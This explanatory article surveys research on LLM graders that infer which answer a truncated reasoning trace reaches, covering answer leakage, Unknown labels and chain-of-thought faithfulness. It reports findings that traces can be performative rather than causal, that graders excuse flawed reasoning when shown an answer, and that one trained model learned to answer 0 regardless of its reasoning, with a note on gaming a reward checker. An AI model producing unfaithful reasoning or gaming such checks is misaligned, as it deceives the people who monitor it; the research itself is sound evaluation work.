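# Grading reasoning traces that never state their answer: how reliable LLM graders are, and what an "Unknown" option does

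## Why a grader has to guess what a reasoning trace concludes

Many large language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. On a multiple-choice exam, the final answer is a single letter. Developers first wanted traces because models get more problems right when they write them. But another reader can also check a trace, because it is in ordinary language, and evaluators now use traces to assess whether a model had decent reasons for its answer as well as whether the answer was correct.

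Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so checking them by hand is slow. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this length as the reason for having a second language model do most of the labelling, with people doing a final pass. The second model is the grader, also called an LLM judge or an autorater. The same paper notes that a trace usually contains many proposed answers but only one final one, so a search for the word "answer" will turn up many candidates that the model later dropped.

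If the trace ends with "so the answer is C", the grader just copies down C. Often that line is missing, either because evaluators deleted it on purpose or because the model never wrote it. The grader then has to infer which option the reasoning leads to. This inferred answer is a guess, and it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

### Correctness, support and cause

*TrAC* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how far to trust a model's answers, uses an invented example to show how inferring an answer from a trace can reveal a mistake in the answer the model returned. A model solving an equation for x divides both sides by 3, gets x − 2 = 8, and then returns 8. Anyone who finishes the working adds 2 and gets 10. The model also gets 10 when the evaluator feeds its trace back and asks for the final answer again.

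The answer 8 is incorrect, and an answer key is enough to show that. It is also unsupported, because a person reading the trace without the final answer would infer a different one. In *Beg to Differ*, a study by Meta researchers of model reasoning in six languages, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) score correctness and support separately. This gives four cases, since a correct or incorrect answer can come with a trace that supports it or one that doesn't. They count a trace as unsupportive if the reader infers a different answer from the model's or can't settle on any answer.

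A trace can support its answer, in this sense, even if it contains a mistake. For example, a trace that argues from a false premise to option B still supports B. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions and found 24 that reached the correct answer but contained a reasoning error. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it on a side path. Seven had errors in supplementary remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer. Only two had a gap in the main argument for the answer. Counting traces with errors would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many fail to support their answers. Flawed reasoning also does not show that the answer is wrong, which *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) attributes to training that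 rewards the outcome without supervising the quality of the reasoning.

The text of a trace also can't show whether writing it produced the answer, because that depends on what happened inside the model. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model commits to its answer. They ran nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks and split each trace into steps. At each step, they used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability it gave the correct answer, and counted anything above 0.3 as commitment. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Commitment and text matched on only 61.9% of steps on average. In the most common type of mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, the internal estimate had stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing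 the text of those steps barely changed final accuracy.

So a trace can argue clearly for C, and every reader can infer C from it, yet the argument may have done little to produce C. Reading more closely doesn't help much. When Li and colleagues gave three LLM graders only the text, the graders put 82% of the inspected cases into a different category of mismatch than the internal readings indicated. Those readings are only a proxy, and they track when the model committed to an answer, not why. Even so, they are enough to show that we can't conclude a trace caused an answer just because it supports that answer.

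Two studies from 2023, before today's reasoning models, examined whether a model's stated reasoning causes its output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt could flip a model's output without changing its stated reasoning, according to the summary in Mittal and Arike's *C²-Faith* (2026). In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or corrupted them and checked whether the output changed. Both studies bear on faithfulness, which some researchers define as a match between the trace and the model's internal computation, while Mittal and Arike define it as whether the trace genuinely supports the answer. An answer inferred from the trace is evidence only about faithfulness in Mittal and Arike's sense.

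### Why evaluators hide the final answer

A grader that sees the answer knows what it should find in the reasoning. This is a problem for the obvious test of support, which is to show the grader everything and ask whether the reasoning backs up the answer. What a grader sees also matters more generally. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), changing only the material shown to three graders on seven public benchmarks made more difference than the choice of grader, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

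The best evidence on visible answers comes from Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took maths problems with sound solutions and broke the reasoning but left a valid answer in place. To do this, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed a premise from the problem, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models then graded the results from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. All nine solved the original problems at least 94.7% of the time, but GPT 5 caught 51.6% of the broken solutions and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The gap was smaller for the 195 people who did a version of the task with grade-school problems. They scored 80.8% on solving and 74.5% on catching flaws.

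In one published example, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the number of trucks must be 20, without deriving it. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks, crediting it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which appears only in the grader's explanation.

Sun and colleagues also checked that the final answer was leading graders to accept flawed solutions. They took such solutions that four open-weight graders had accepted, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped to rejection, depending on the grader. Graders should reject a solution with a wrong answer, but the reasoning was just as flawed before the change.

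Yeadon and colleagues found something similar. They gave seven graders physics solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told them that this answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the graders flagged as containing an error was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no reference answer. In 177 cases, a grader without a reference answer had identified the exact faulty step. In 98 of those cases, the same grader passed the solution when told the wrong answer was correct.

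Both experiments test whether reasoning is sound and don't directly measure whether it supports a particular answer. In the physics study, the model's own answer stayed visible throughout, so the endorsement caused the damage there. That graders excuse bad reasoning when they approve of the answer suggests they will also find support for whatever answer the model gave. This is an inference, but a small one, and hiding the answer takes little effort. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) hides both the answer and the question. Its grader gets the trace and the list of valid letters, and returns one letter or "N".

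Graders still fill gaps in the reasoning when the answer is hidden. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of sound mathematical solutions, and at the highest rate three graders still scored them around 3 out of 4 for completeness. In a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model drew a conclusion without citing the rule that justified it. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM graders accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

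### How a trace comes to have no answer

In the simplest case, the evaluator removes the answer before grading, as Ovalle and colleagues do. The remaining reasoning may still point clearly to one answer. Evaluators can also remove more than they meant to. The grader in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* reads at most 6,000 characters of each trace, so an "N" on a long trace could mean that the conclusion was in the part it didn't receive.

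A model can also hit its length limit, which was 4,096 tokens per response in the Ovalle study, and stop mid-thought. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies this problem in pruned models, which have been made smaller so that they need less compute and which often run out of tokens before finishing. The grader in that study receives the correct answer and has to say whether the trace asserts it as its own result. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or to infer an answer from incomplete reasoning. This rule suits a trace that broke off, since nobody knows how the model would have continued, but not one whose last line an evaluator deleted, because the grader's task there is to infer the answer.

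Graders can also exhaust their output budget before giving a verdict, and a verdict missing for that reason is not evidence about the trace. In one of the comparisons by Yeadon and colleagues, Fable 5 produced usable pairs of verdicts for only 38 of 50 solutions because some of its outputs ran out of budget.

Finally, the model may finish its reasoning and still not choose an answer. This is the only case in which the missing answer is evidence about the reasoning. A grader that sees only the text may be unable to tell these cases apart, because in each one the text ends without a conclusion. The evaluator usually can, by recording what the preparation removed and whether the model reached its cap. Without that record, the Unknown grades mix traces where the model was undecided with traces that lack an answer because of how the experiment was run.

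### The World Bank trace

Ovalle and colleagues publish an undecided trace. The question, from the benchmark's *global facts* set, asks what share of the world's population lived in low and lower-middle income countries, those with incomes of $1,230 per person or less, according to a 1997 World Bank finding. The options are 25%, 40%, 55% and 75%, and the answer key gives 75%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered in Korean, and a translation model put its response into English before grading.

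The trace starts with a caveat that the model lacks the detailed data and will have to rely on general inferences. It then lists India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan as populous countries in the group and estimates that the share "may be over 40%", followed by a request for more data. The last paragraph of the trace ends with a suggested value near the median, "such as 40% or 55%, but more data is necessary".

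A careful reader would call this inconclusive. There is some support for 55%, because "over 40%", taken strictly, rules out 25% and 40%, and the model mentions only 55% of the two remaining options. But the estimate is hedged with "may be", and 40% returns as a possibility in the last paragraph. The appeal to the median is only a guessing strategy, and it can't decide between 40% and 55% because both are equally far from the median of the four options, 47.5%. The grader in the study, which had an Unknown option, chose Unknown.

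A forced-choice grader has to pick one of the listed answers. It would presumably choose 40% or 55%, and its output would not show that the choice was nearly random. A grader that had memorized the World Bank's figure, or the populations of the four countries, might choose 75%, which appears nowhere in the trace.

Ovalle and colleagues print the trace without the model's final answer, so the table below tries two possibilities.

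| Who reads the trace | Inferred answer | Result if the model answered 40% | Result if the model answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | Inconclusive | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Forced-choice grader | 40% or 55% | Supported or unsupported, depending on the pick | Unsupported |
| Grader that knows the figure | 75% | Unsupported | Supported |

The careful reader's verdict is "unsupported" whatever the model answered. The forced-choice grader may mark 40% as supported, even though the trace supports 55% equally well. The grader that has the correct figure errs when the model is right. It would report that the reasoning leads to 75%, when the model could only have reached that answer by some route it never wrote down. If the model had answered 40%, the same grader would have agreed with the careful reader, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed this error.

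## Removing the answer and wording the grader's question

The World Bank trace never reached an answer, so there was little to remove before grading. Most traces are harder to prepare because models tend to state an answer partway through the reasoning and again at the end. A trace might contain "so it must be B", a few sentences of checking, and then the final answer B. If the evaluator deletes only the last line, the grader can still copy the earlier B, a problem called answer leakage.

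Deleting every sentence that states an answer often deletes the argument too, because the same sentence can contain both. One of the example traces in the grading prompt of Ovalle and colleagues is a single sentence: "I think the answer is B because Mars is the biggest planet." Deleting it leaves the grader with nothing to read. Blanking out only the letter B would still reveal the answer, since Mars is option B. On factual questions like this one, the reason for an answer may name the answer, and when it does, no edit can remove the answer and keep the reason.

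### Finding answers inside the reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's trace and checked whether they could finish the problem. They had to deal with leakage because a weak model that finds the answer in the text can copy it, and the reasoning then looks more helpful than it was. The traces came from 12 reasoning models working on competition mathematics (the MATH set), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

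For MATH, the search rules looked for the correct answer in a box, after "therefore", after a phrase like "the answer is", or standing alone in the text. Boxed answers made up 46.8% of the matches, and answers standing alone made up 10.7%. The rule for answers standing alone is the most likely to produce false matches, because the correct number can also appear as an intermediate result.

Search rules don't work well on multiple-choice questions, where every trace is full of option letters, so Roytburg and colleagues used a small language model, Google's Gemma 4 12B. It reads one sentence at a time, along with the text before it, and replies with A, B, C or D if the sentence states the reasoning model's conclusion, and with N otherwise. A sentence like "only X works" counts as a conclusion. Sentences that list, test, doubt or reject options get an N, as do tentative ones like "X seems plausible".

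They then labelled 205 candidate sentences by hand. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged sentences that state an answer, recall is the share of answer-stating sentences that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two. The last three columns cover only traces that reached the correct answer.

| Problem set | Sentences labelled by hand | Precision | Recall | F1 | Traces with a detected answer | Median first appearance | First appearance before halfway |
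|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 83.9% | 87% of the way through | 15.6% |
| GPQA | 37 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 97.9% | 88% | 12.6% |
| LSAT | 68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 98.1% | 89% | 10.2% |

A typical correct trace of 100 sentences would first state its answer at around sentence 88. These traces contain only the reasoning, which the researchers had already separated from the final response. An evaluator who hid only the final response would therefore leave the answer in nearly all of the multiple-choice traces.

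The detectors are mediocre, so the exact positions are uncertain. The GPQA check contained only seven sentences that stated an answer, and the figures imply that the detector found six of them and wrongly flagged three other sentences. A single false alarm on the correct letter can make the answer seem to appear too early, and false alarms are more likely in long traces. The true first appearances on GPQA and LSAT may therefore be somewhat later than the table shows. But leakage would still be common unless the detectors were much worse than this.

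Leakage also affected how models ranked. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded the cases in which the weak model had already seen the answer, Kimi K2 Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, while every other model stayed within two places on MATH and LSAT. In comparisons of how well models' reasoning supports their answers, a model that states its answer early and often will get an easier test than one that doesn't.

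Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Reasoning that Travels*, but split each trace into ten segments and looked for the first that states the complete correct answer. They searched for the number on AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the detector on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option exam questions, and on ZebraLogic, whose puzzles ask for a complete table matching people and their attributes to houses.

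That detector receives the correct answer and the ten segments. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem, give credit for hints, or piece the answer together from separate steps. Cheng and colleagues inspected 50 of its labels on each of the two sets and agreed with all 100, though 50 out of 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% on each set. Their detector had an easier task than Gemma, since it was given the answer to look for and only had to place it within a tenth of the trace.

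They compared where each trace stated its answer with where other models could first answer correctly from the partial trace, without reasoning any further. On AIME, 94.5% of these first successes came at or after the segment that stated the answer, so the other models were mostly repeating an answer they had been shown. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before that segment, but those models' prior knowledge may explain this as much as the trace does.

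In ZebraLogic, an answer can also leak one table entry at a time. 40.1% of first successes came before the complete table appeared. But by the time of the first success, the trace had already stated 82.8% of the table's entries on average, so deleting the final table would hide very little.

The search rules for MATH and the DeepSeek detector look for the correct answer, but truncation requires finding the answer the model gave. Evaluators who use them for truncation should therefore supply the model's answer instead. Otherwise, if the model answered B and the key is C, the detector will search for C and miss "so it must be B". Gemma's prompt works without this change because it reports any letter.

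An evaluator who finds leaked answers could cut each trace at the first stated answer, but that discards everything afterwards, including any point where the model changed its answer. In 10% to 16% of the correct traces above, it would discard more than half the text. It seems better to keep the text, record which traces still state an answer, and report the two groups separately, because only the traces without a stated answer test whether the grader can infer it.

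### Four questions about the same trace

A label can be correct even when the trace leaks its answer, since a trace that argues for B and then states B does support B. But a grader that copies the letter would return the same label if the argument were missing or pointed to C. How much this matters depends on which of at least four questions the evaluator wants to answer.

The simplest question to ask a grader is which answer the trace states. Roytburg and colleagues put this question to Gemma, which should return the letter stated in the trace. The question works for reading answers off complete responses, but it is useless on a properly truncated trace, which should no longer state an answer.

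An evaluator can instead ask the grader which answer the trace most likely reached, as Ovalle and colleagues do. This lets the grader infer a conclusion that the model never wrote down, but it also encourages the grader to guess, since one option is nearly always slightly more likely than the others.

Asking whether the trace gives enough evidence for one answer sets a higher bar. The World Bank trace leans slightly towards 55%, so 55% is a defensible reply to "most likely", but hardly anyone would say that the trace gives enough evidence for it. The people in the study by Ovalle and colleagues were working to this higher bar, at least on paper: they could mark a trace "inconclusive" when the reasoning provided insufficient evidence. The paper describes the people and the grader as applying identical criteria, but the grader's prompt asks for the most likely answer. When a person and the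 grader disagree about a weak trace, both may have followed their instructions. (How weak a trace should be before it counts as Unknown is a separate problem.)

The last option is to show the grader the model's answer and ask whether it follows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, did this with models they had trained on scarce or unreliable feedback. They wanted to know whether the models' correct answers came with reasoning that led to them. OpenAI's o3 sees the problem, the reasoning and the final answer, and picks one of three labels:

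- 1 if the reasoning is a coherent derivation that would lead to the answer;
- 0.5 if it moves towards the answer but has major gaps or serious errors;
- 0 if it doesn't support the answer.

The instructions allow minor algebra slips and state that a wrong answer can still earn a 1. But the middle label mixes how clearly a trace supports an answer with whether its reasoning is sound. A trace that argues clearly for B but makes a serious mistake is supposed to get 0.5, the same as one that barely argues for any answer.

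The question can help catch a model whose final answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. Rahman and colleagues rewarded one of the models for agreeing with its own other attempts at the same problem, and it learned to answer 0 regardless of the problem. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. A grader that sees the 0 should notice that the reasoning supports a different answer, while a grader that doesn't see it should infer 68.4 grams, which can then be compared with the 0 to reveal the same mismatch.

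To test the labels, they had two other models grade the same outputs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond that expected by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.752 between o3 and GPT-OSS-20B and 0.649 between o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. This agreement is decent, but it was measured on only 16 outputs from one small model at three points in its training. With so few outputs, changing a single label can move kappa by around 0.1, about the difference between the two values.

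Agreement between graders also can't reveal a mistake they share. All three saw the final answer, and experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Yeadon and colleagues suggest that graders grade reasoning more leniently when they accept its answer. Rahman and colleagues also compared the labels with a few human judgments and describe the alignment as fair, but they give no figure.

Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) use a much more lenient version of the grader's question in *Escape the Language Prior*. They train models to reason about audio recordings, and part of the training reward depends on a Qwen3 model that compares the reasoning with the final answer. This checker replies NO only if the reasoning's conclusion disagrees with the answer or the reasoning visibly breaks off, and YES otherwise. It doesn't see the question the trained model was answering, which makes it harder to work out its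 own answer.

Suppose the model had answered 40% to the World Bank question. A grader following these instructions literally would reply YES, because the reasoning doesn't break off and its closing suggestion of "40% or 55%" doesn't contradict 40%. Ovalle and colleagues would count the same answer as unsupported. Both rules make sense for their purpose. Xiao and colleagues want to penalize models for contradicting themselves, and a model that ends its reasoning undecided hasn't done that. But a model could earn this part of the reward by restating its answer at the end of its reasoning, whatever came before, so a high share of YES replies would be weak evidence that the reasoning supports the answers.

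The NO label is also flawed because it covers both contradictions and traces that stop too early. Penalizing both may be right in training, but an evaluation needs a separate label for each.

### The protocol step by step

Ovalle and colleagues take their questions from GlobalMMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions. They prompt each model to think step by step and put its answer in answer tags, so a program can extract the letter regardless of the language.

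A model, Cohere's Command R+, then translates responses in Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean into English, because language models tend to do better with English input. The grader therefore reads only the translations of these responses, and small words can decide a grade. For example, the "may be" that hedges the estimate in the World Bank trace is translated from Korean. If the translator had dropped it, the case for 55% would have looked stronger.

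The published check on translation quality is small. A native Spanish speaker read 30 translated Spanish responses and marked errors in two. That is reassuring about Spanish, but it is weak evidence about Korean or Hindi, which are much further from English.

The researchers describe truncating the traces by removing the final answer, and they don't mention removing anything else. The answer tags make this step easy, but they don't mark statements like "so it must be B" in the middle of the reasoning. Based on the figures from Roytburg and colleagues, many of the truncated traces probably still stated their answer. The share could be quite different from theirs, though, because several of the models tested here aren't built to produce long reasoning.

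The grader is Llama 4 Scout, which is also one of the six models under test. It receives the question, the four options with "E. Unknown" added as a fifth, and the truncated trace. It runs at temperature 0, a setting that makes its output close to deterministic. The rest of the prompt consists of instructions, a list of nine types of reasoning error, and three worked examples. The grader has to return JSON, a structured format that a program can read, with these fields in this order:

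1. for each of the options A to D, whether the trace mentions it and whether the trace favours it;
2. a list of the option or options that the trace most likely concluded;
3. a short explanation for each option on that list;
4. the types of error in the trace;
5. a short explanation of each error;
6. the grader's answer, from A to E.

The list in the second field is more informative than the final letter. If a trace fits two options, the grader should list both and then answer E. An evaluator who keeps the list can tell a trace that fits both 40% and 55% from one that doesn't support any option, even though both are graded E.

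The grader is supposed to infer the answer before looking for errors, but it gives its final letter after listing the errors, which might push it towards Unknown (E). The list of likely answers is safer because it comes before the errors. It would be worth checking how often the grader lists only one likely answer but still chooses E.

The fields can also expose a plain mistake, as one of the published outputs shows. The question asks where the greatest population growth has taken place. Options A and D both name Africa and call it the poorest region, but A adds that it has the lowest economic growth and D that its growth is steady. The trace, translated from Ukrainian, rejects A because African countries have had significant growth, and it settles on D. The grader answers A, but its explanation is that Africa is the poorest region and has significant economic growth, which is the trace's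 argument for D.

The grader seems to have followed the argument but attached the wrong letter. It could also have favoured A for some other reason, and the output doesn't show which happened. Either way, the trace supports D, but if the model answered D, the study would count that answer as unsupported. In the per-option fields, the grader marked both A and D as favoured, yet it named only one. A program could flag every output with this pattern for a person to check.

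### What the three examples teach

A grader may follow the worked examples in a prompt like this more closely than the instructions. Ovalle and colleagues use two questions as examples. The first asks which planet is the largest, with the options Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Venus.

In one example, the trace is the sentence about Mars being the biggest planet. The grader should answer B, for Mars, and record an unsupported claim. The claim is false, but there is no doubt about which option the trace supports.

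Another example asks which animal is known as the king of the jungle. The trace opens with "The answer is Lions", gives a reason, and adds that tigers are also known as the kings of the jungle. The grader should list both lion and tiger and answer E (Unknown). This reading is stricter than necessary. The trace states lion as its answer, and someone asked for the most likely answer might well say lion too, treating the remark about tigers as an aside. The example teaches the grader to choose Unknown when a trace supports two options, even if it names one of them as its answer.

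The remaining example is also about planets. The trace rules out Earth because it is 5 feet, Mars because it is 2 feet and Venus because it is 1 foot. It never mentions Jupiter, option C, but the grader should answer C because it is the only option left. The per-option fields record C as neither mentioned nor favoured, so a program that inferred the answer from those fields alone would get this example wrong. The example also treats the trace as free of errors even though the sizes are absurd, so the grader apparently isn't supposed to check facts.

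Of the three examples, only the elimination one resembles a truncated trace whose conclusion the grader has to infer. The traces in the other two contain an explicit answer, which truncation is meant to remove.

### Does the prompt forbid outside knowledge?

The instructions don't explicitly tell the grader to ignore what it knows about the subject or to refrain from solving the question. They ask for the answer that the reasoning trace "most likely supported or concluded", which implies that the grader's own opinion is irrelevant. But the grader can see the question and the options, so it could still use its own knowledge and solve the question.

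That leaves only the examples to convey this. The table compares the label each example teaches with the answer its trace states outright and the answer a well-informed grader would give without reading the trace.

| Example trace | Answer stated outright | Label in the prompt | Answer from general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is the biggest planet | B (Mars) | B | C (Jupiter) |
| Lions, but also tigers | A (lion) | E | A (lion) |
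| Earth, Mars and Venus ruled out | None | C | C (Jupiter) |

The Mars example shows most clearly that the grader shouldn't answer from its own knowledge, since doing so would give Jupiter, which is wrong in that example. The lion example helps a bit, because the label is E even though lion is the conventional answer. The elimination example doesn't help, since a grader that ignored the trace and answered the question itself would also say Jupiter.

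This is a pity, because it is the only example that requires inference, and outside knowledge can affect an inference without anyone noticing. When the answer isn't stated in the trace, the grader has to supply the last step and may do so from memory. If the trace plainly stated B, the grader would have to contradict it to answer C.

Other researchers state the restriction in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues tell their detector, "Do not solve the problem yourself." Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tell their grader to judge only what was explicitly stated. Ovalle and colleagues tried their own framework on a small sample of that paper's yes-or-no comparison questions, but their prompt has no such rule.

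They couldn't have copied it unchanged, because a grader that may use only explicit statements would handle the Mars trace correctly but would have to answer Unknown on the elimination trace, which never mentions Jupiter. On well-truncated traces, it would repeatedly choose Unknown for reasoning that any person could follow to its conclusion. The rule suits complete responses, where the answer should be in the text and a grader that infers is probably making things up.

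A prompt for truncated traces has to allow inference from what the trace states but forbid the use of facts from anywhere else. The instruction not to solve the problem comes close, because it forbids the shortcut without demanding an explicit answer. A small edit to the elimination example could also illustrate the point. If the trace ruled out Earth, Jupiter and Venus, the only planet left would be Mars, and a grader could reach that label only by reading the trace.

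## What an Unknown option means and when a grader should use it

A grader that isn't allowed to fill gaps from its own knowledge needs an option for traces that don't lead to an answer. Ovalle and colleagues gave theirs a fifth option, "E. Unknown", but this label can mean two different things.

Unknown can mean that the trace reaches no single conclusion. On the World Bank trace, for example, even a perfect grader would have to choose Unknown. But it can also mean that the grader can't tell what the trace concludes. If a trace compares options B and C and ends with "so the latter fits better", but a translator has swapped the order of the two, the grader can't work out which option the model chose.

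In the World Bank case the trace is inconclusive, while in the translation case the grader is unsure. One way to distinguish the two is to consult a better reader. Someone who reads the original language could resolve the translation case, but would presumably agree that the World Bank trace is inconclusive. An inconclusive trace is a finding about the model under test, whereas the measurement has failed if the grader is unsure.

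### What existing labels merge

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one book has fewer pages than another. Their grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the whole response, including the stated answer, and picks YES, NO, REFUSED or UNKNOWN. REFUSED covers responses that decline to answer or say that neither comparison holds, and its examples include "I don't know". UNKNOWN covers responses that can't make the comparison, that reject the question's premise, or that give no clear yes or no.

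These definitions overlap, since "I don't know" and "I cannot determine" mean much the same thing. This does little harm, because the researchers merge the two labels into one Unknown before analysing the results. But the merged label covers a model that lacked information, one that objected to a film that doesn't exist, and one that argued for both sides. These all describe the response, so a grader that is itself unsure has no label and has to guess or use UNKNOWN. Graders should rarely be unsure when the answer is visible, but they would probably be unsure more often on truncated traces.

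Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) have the opposite problem in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, where they barely define their "Unclear" label. They train a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then check whether its reasoning now supports a different answer. GPT-4o mini compares the traces from before and after this training. It replies "Yes" if they argue for the same option, "No" if they argue for different ones, and "Unclear" if "the answer is unclear".

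The answer in question could be the one that a trace supports or the grader's own answer to the yes-or-no question. The grader would presumably choose "Unclear" for a trace that backs two options, or for a pair of traces it couldn't follow. Depending on the model and dataset, it said that the traces supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases. Tutek and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining cases were "Unclear", though the grader also had to write a one-sentence explanation, which would help to sort them.

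In the prompt from Ovalle and colleagues, E covers both traces that support no option and traces that support several. The grader's list of likely answers distinguishes the two cases. The error type "Multiple Answers" should too, but the worked example about lions and tigers labels this error "Multiple Options Supported", which isn't in the prompt's list of error types. If a grader copies the label from the example, a program searching for "Multiple Answers" will miss it.

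The table shows where each kind of trace ends up. Some entries are readings of the definitions, because the prompts don't address every case.

| Label set | Trace backs two options | Trace backs none | Grader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | UNKNOWN | REFUSED or UNKNOWN | No label |
| Tutek and colleagues | Probably "Unclear" | Probably "Unclear" | "Unclear" |
| Ovalle and colleagues, grader | E, with both options listed | E | Probably E |
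| Ovalle and colleagues, people | "Inconclusive" | "Inconclusive" | No label |

Papers also disagree about hedged answers. Suppose the World Bank trace had ended with "probably 55%, but I can't be sure without more data". *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which sorts model responses into six categories, would count this as an answer, because its definition includes hedged responses that still supply one. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), by contrast, uses a grader that marks a response REFUSED if it expresses any inability to answer, even if an answer follows.

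A grader could apply either rule consistently. The rule that accepts hedged answers fits better here because the aim is to find out which answer the reasoning leads to, not how confident the model sounded. Under the stricter rule, a grader would mark many cautious but readable traces as Unknown.

*RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer from a supplied text, shows how to split a broad label. It has separate codes for contradictory text, missing information, ambiguous questions and several other problems. When more than one code fits, the model must pick the first in a fixed order, where contradictory text comes before missing information. A trace grader needs a similar rule, since the World Bank trace contains both support for two options and a complaint about missing data.

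### When abstaining beats guessing

How unsure should a grader be before it declines to name an option? The answer depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with no label. Say that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and Unknown costs *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the grader's likeliest option has probability *p* of being the one the trace concludes, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The grader should therefore choose Unknown when

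1 − *p* > *c*.

Suppose a grader gives the four options probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Naming the most likely option has an expected loss of 0.55. If *c*, the loss for answering Unknown, is 0.3, the grader should abstain. If *c* is 0.6, it should name the option, even though that option is probably wrong.

| Cost of Unknown | Expected cost of naming the likeliest option | Better choice | Lowest probability at which naming is at least as good |
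|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | Unknown | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | Name the option | 0.40 |

With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.25. So if *c* is 0.75 or more, a grader never does better on average by choosing Unknown than by choosing the most likely option.

The choice of *c* should depend on what happens to a trace after the grader marks it Unknown. If a person rereads the trace, *c* is the value of that person's time relative to the damage a wrong label does. Ovalle and colleagues instead count an Unknown against the model, as they would a mismatched option, so abstaining on a trace that supports the model's answer is as damaging as naming the wrong option.

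This rule works when the grader is unsure which option the trace concludes, but not when the trace is inconclusive. The probabilities measure the grader's doubt between options, on the assumption that the trace concludes one of them. If it concludes none, no option is correct, and the grader may be certain of that. Raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.6 gives a grader good reason to guess more often, but it doesn't affect whether the World Bank trace reaches a conclusion.

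The two are easy to confuse because the same numbers could describe either. A grader might report 0.45 and 0.35 because it can't decode the trace, or because it can decode the trace and finds arguments for both options, with slightly more support for one. The numbers belong in the formula only in the first case.

The fix is to treat "no single conclusion" as a possible finding with its own probability. On the World Bank trace, a grader might give this finding a probability of 0.8, the answer 55% a probability of 0.15, and the answer 40% a probability of 0.05. Reporting that the trace is inconclusive then has an expected penalty of 0.2. This is less than the penalty for abstaining, *c*, if *c* is 0.3, so the grader should report the finding. If Unknown is the only label for both inconclusive traces and abstentions, readers can't tell that the grader was fairly sure.

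Language models don't necessarily follow such a rule, and the probabilities they report can be badly off. An evaluator would have to check these probabilities against traces that people have labelled. Roughly 70% of the labels to which the grader assigned a probability of about 0.7 should be right.

### Conflicting thresholds in one study

The prompt used by Ovalle and colleagues sets conflicting thresholds and doesn't mention the consequences of a wrong choice. It first tells the grader to infer the most likely option even if the support is "weak, confused, ambiguous, or based on assumptions". A few lines later, it tells the grader to select E if the trace doesn't clearly lean towards any option or "ambiguously supports multiple options". An ambiguous trace should therefore get a named option under the first instruction and an E under the second.

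The opening corresponds to a *c* of 0.75 or above, where the grader always names an answer. The numbered steps further down are close to the other extreme, since they have the grader commit when it can infer the conclusion "unambiguously". A grader with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 could justify either naming an answer or choosing Unknown.

The people in the study had yet another threshold, sufficient evidence. It isn't just a stricter version of the grader's rule, because a trace can lean clearly towards B for one weak reason, or contain plenty of evidence that is split between B and C.

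| Trace | Likeliest option, however weak | Clear lean required | Sufficient evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vague reason for B, nothing for the others | B | B | Inconclusive |
| Strong case for B, almost as strong for C | B | Unknown | Unclear, as evidence isn't lacking |
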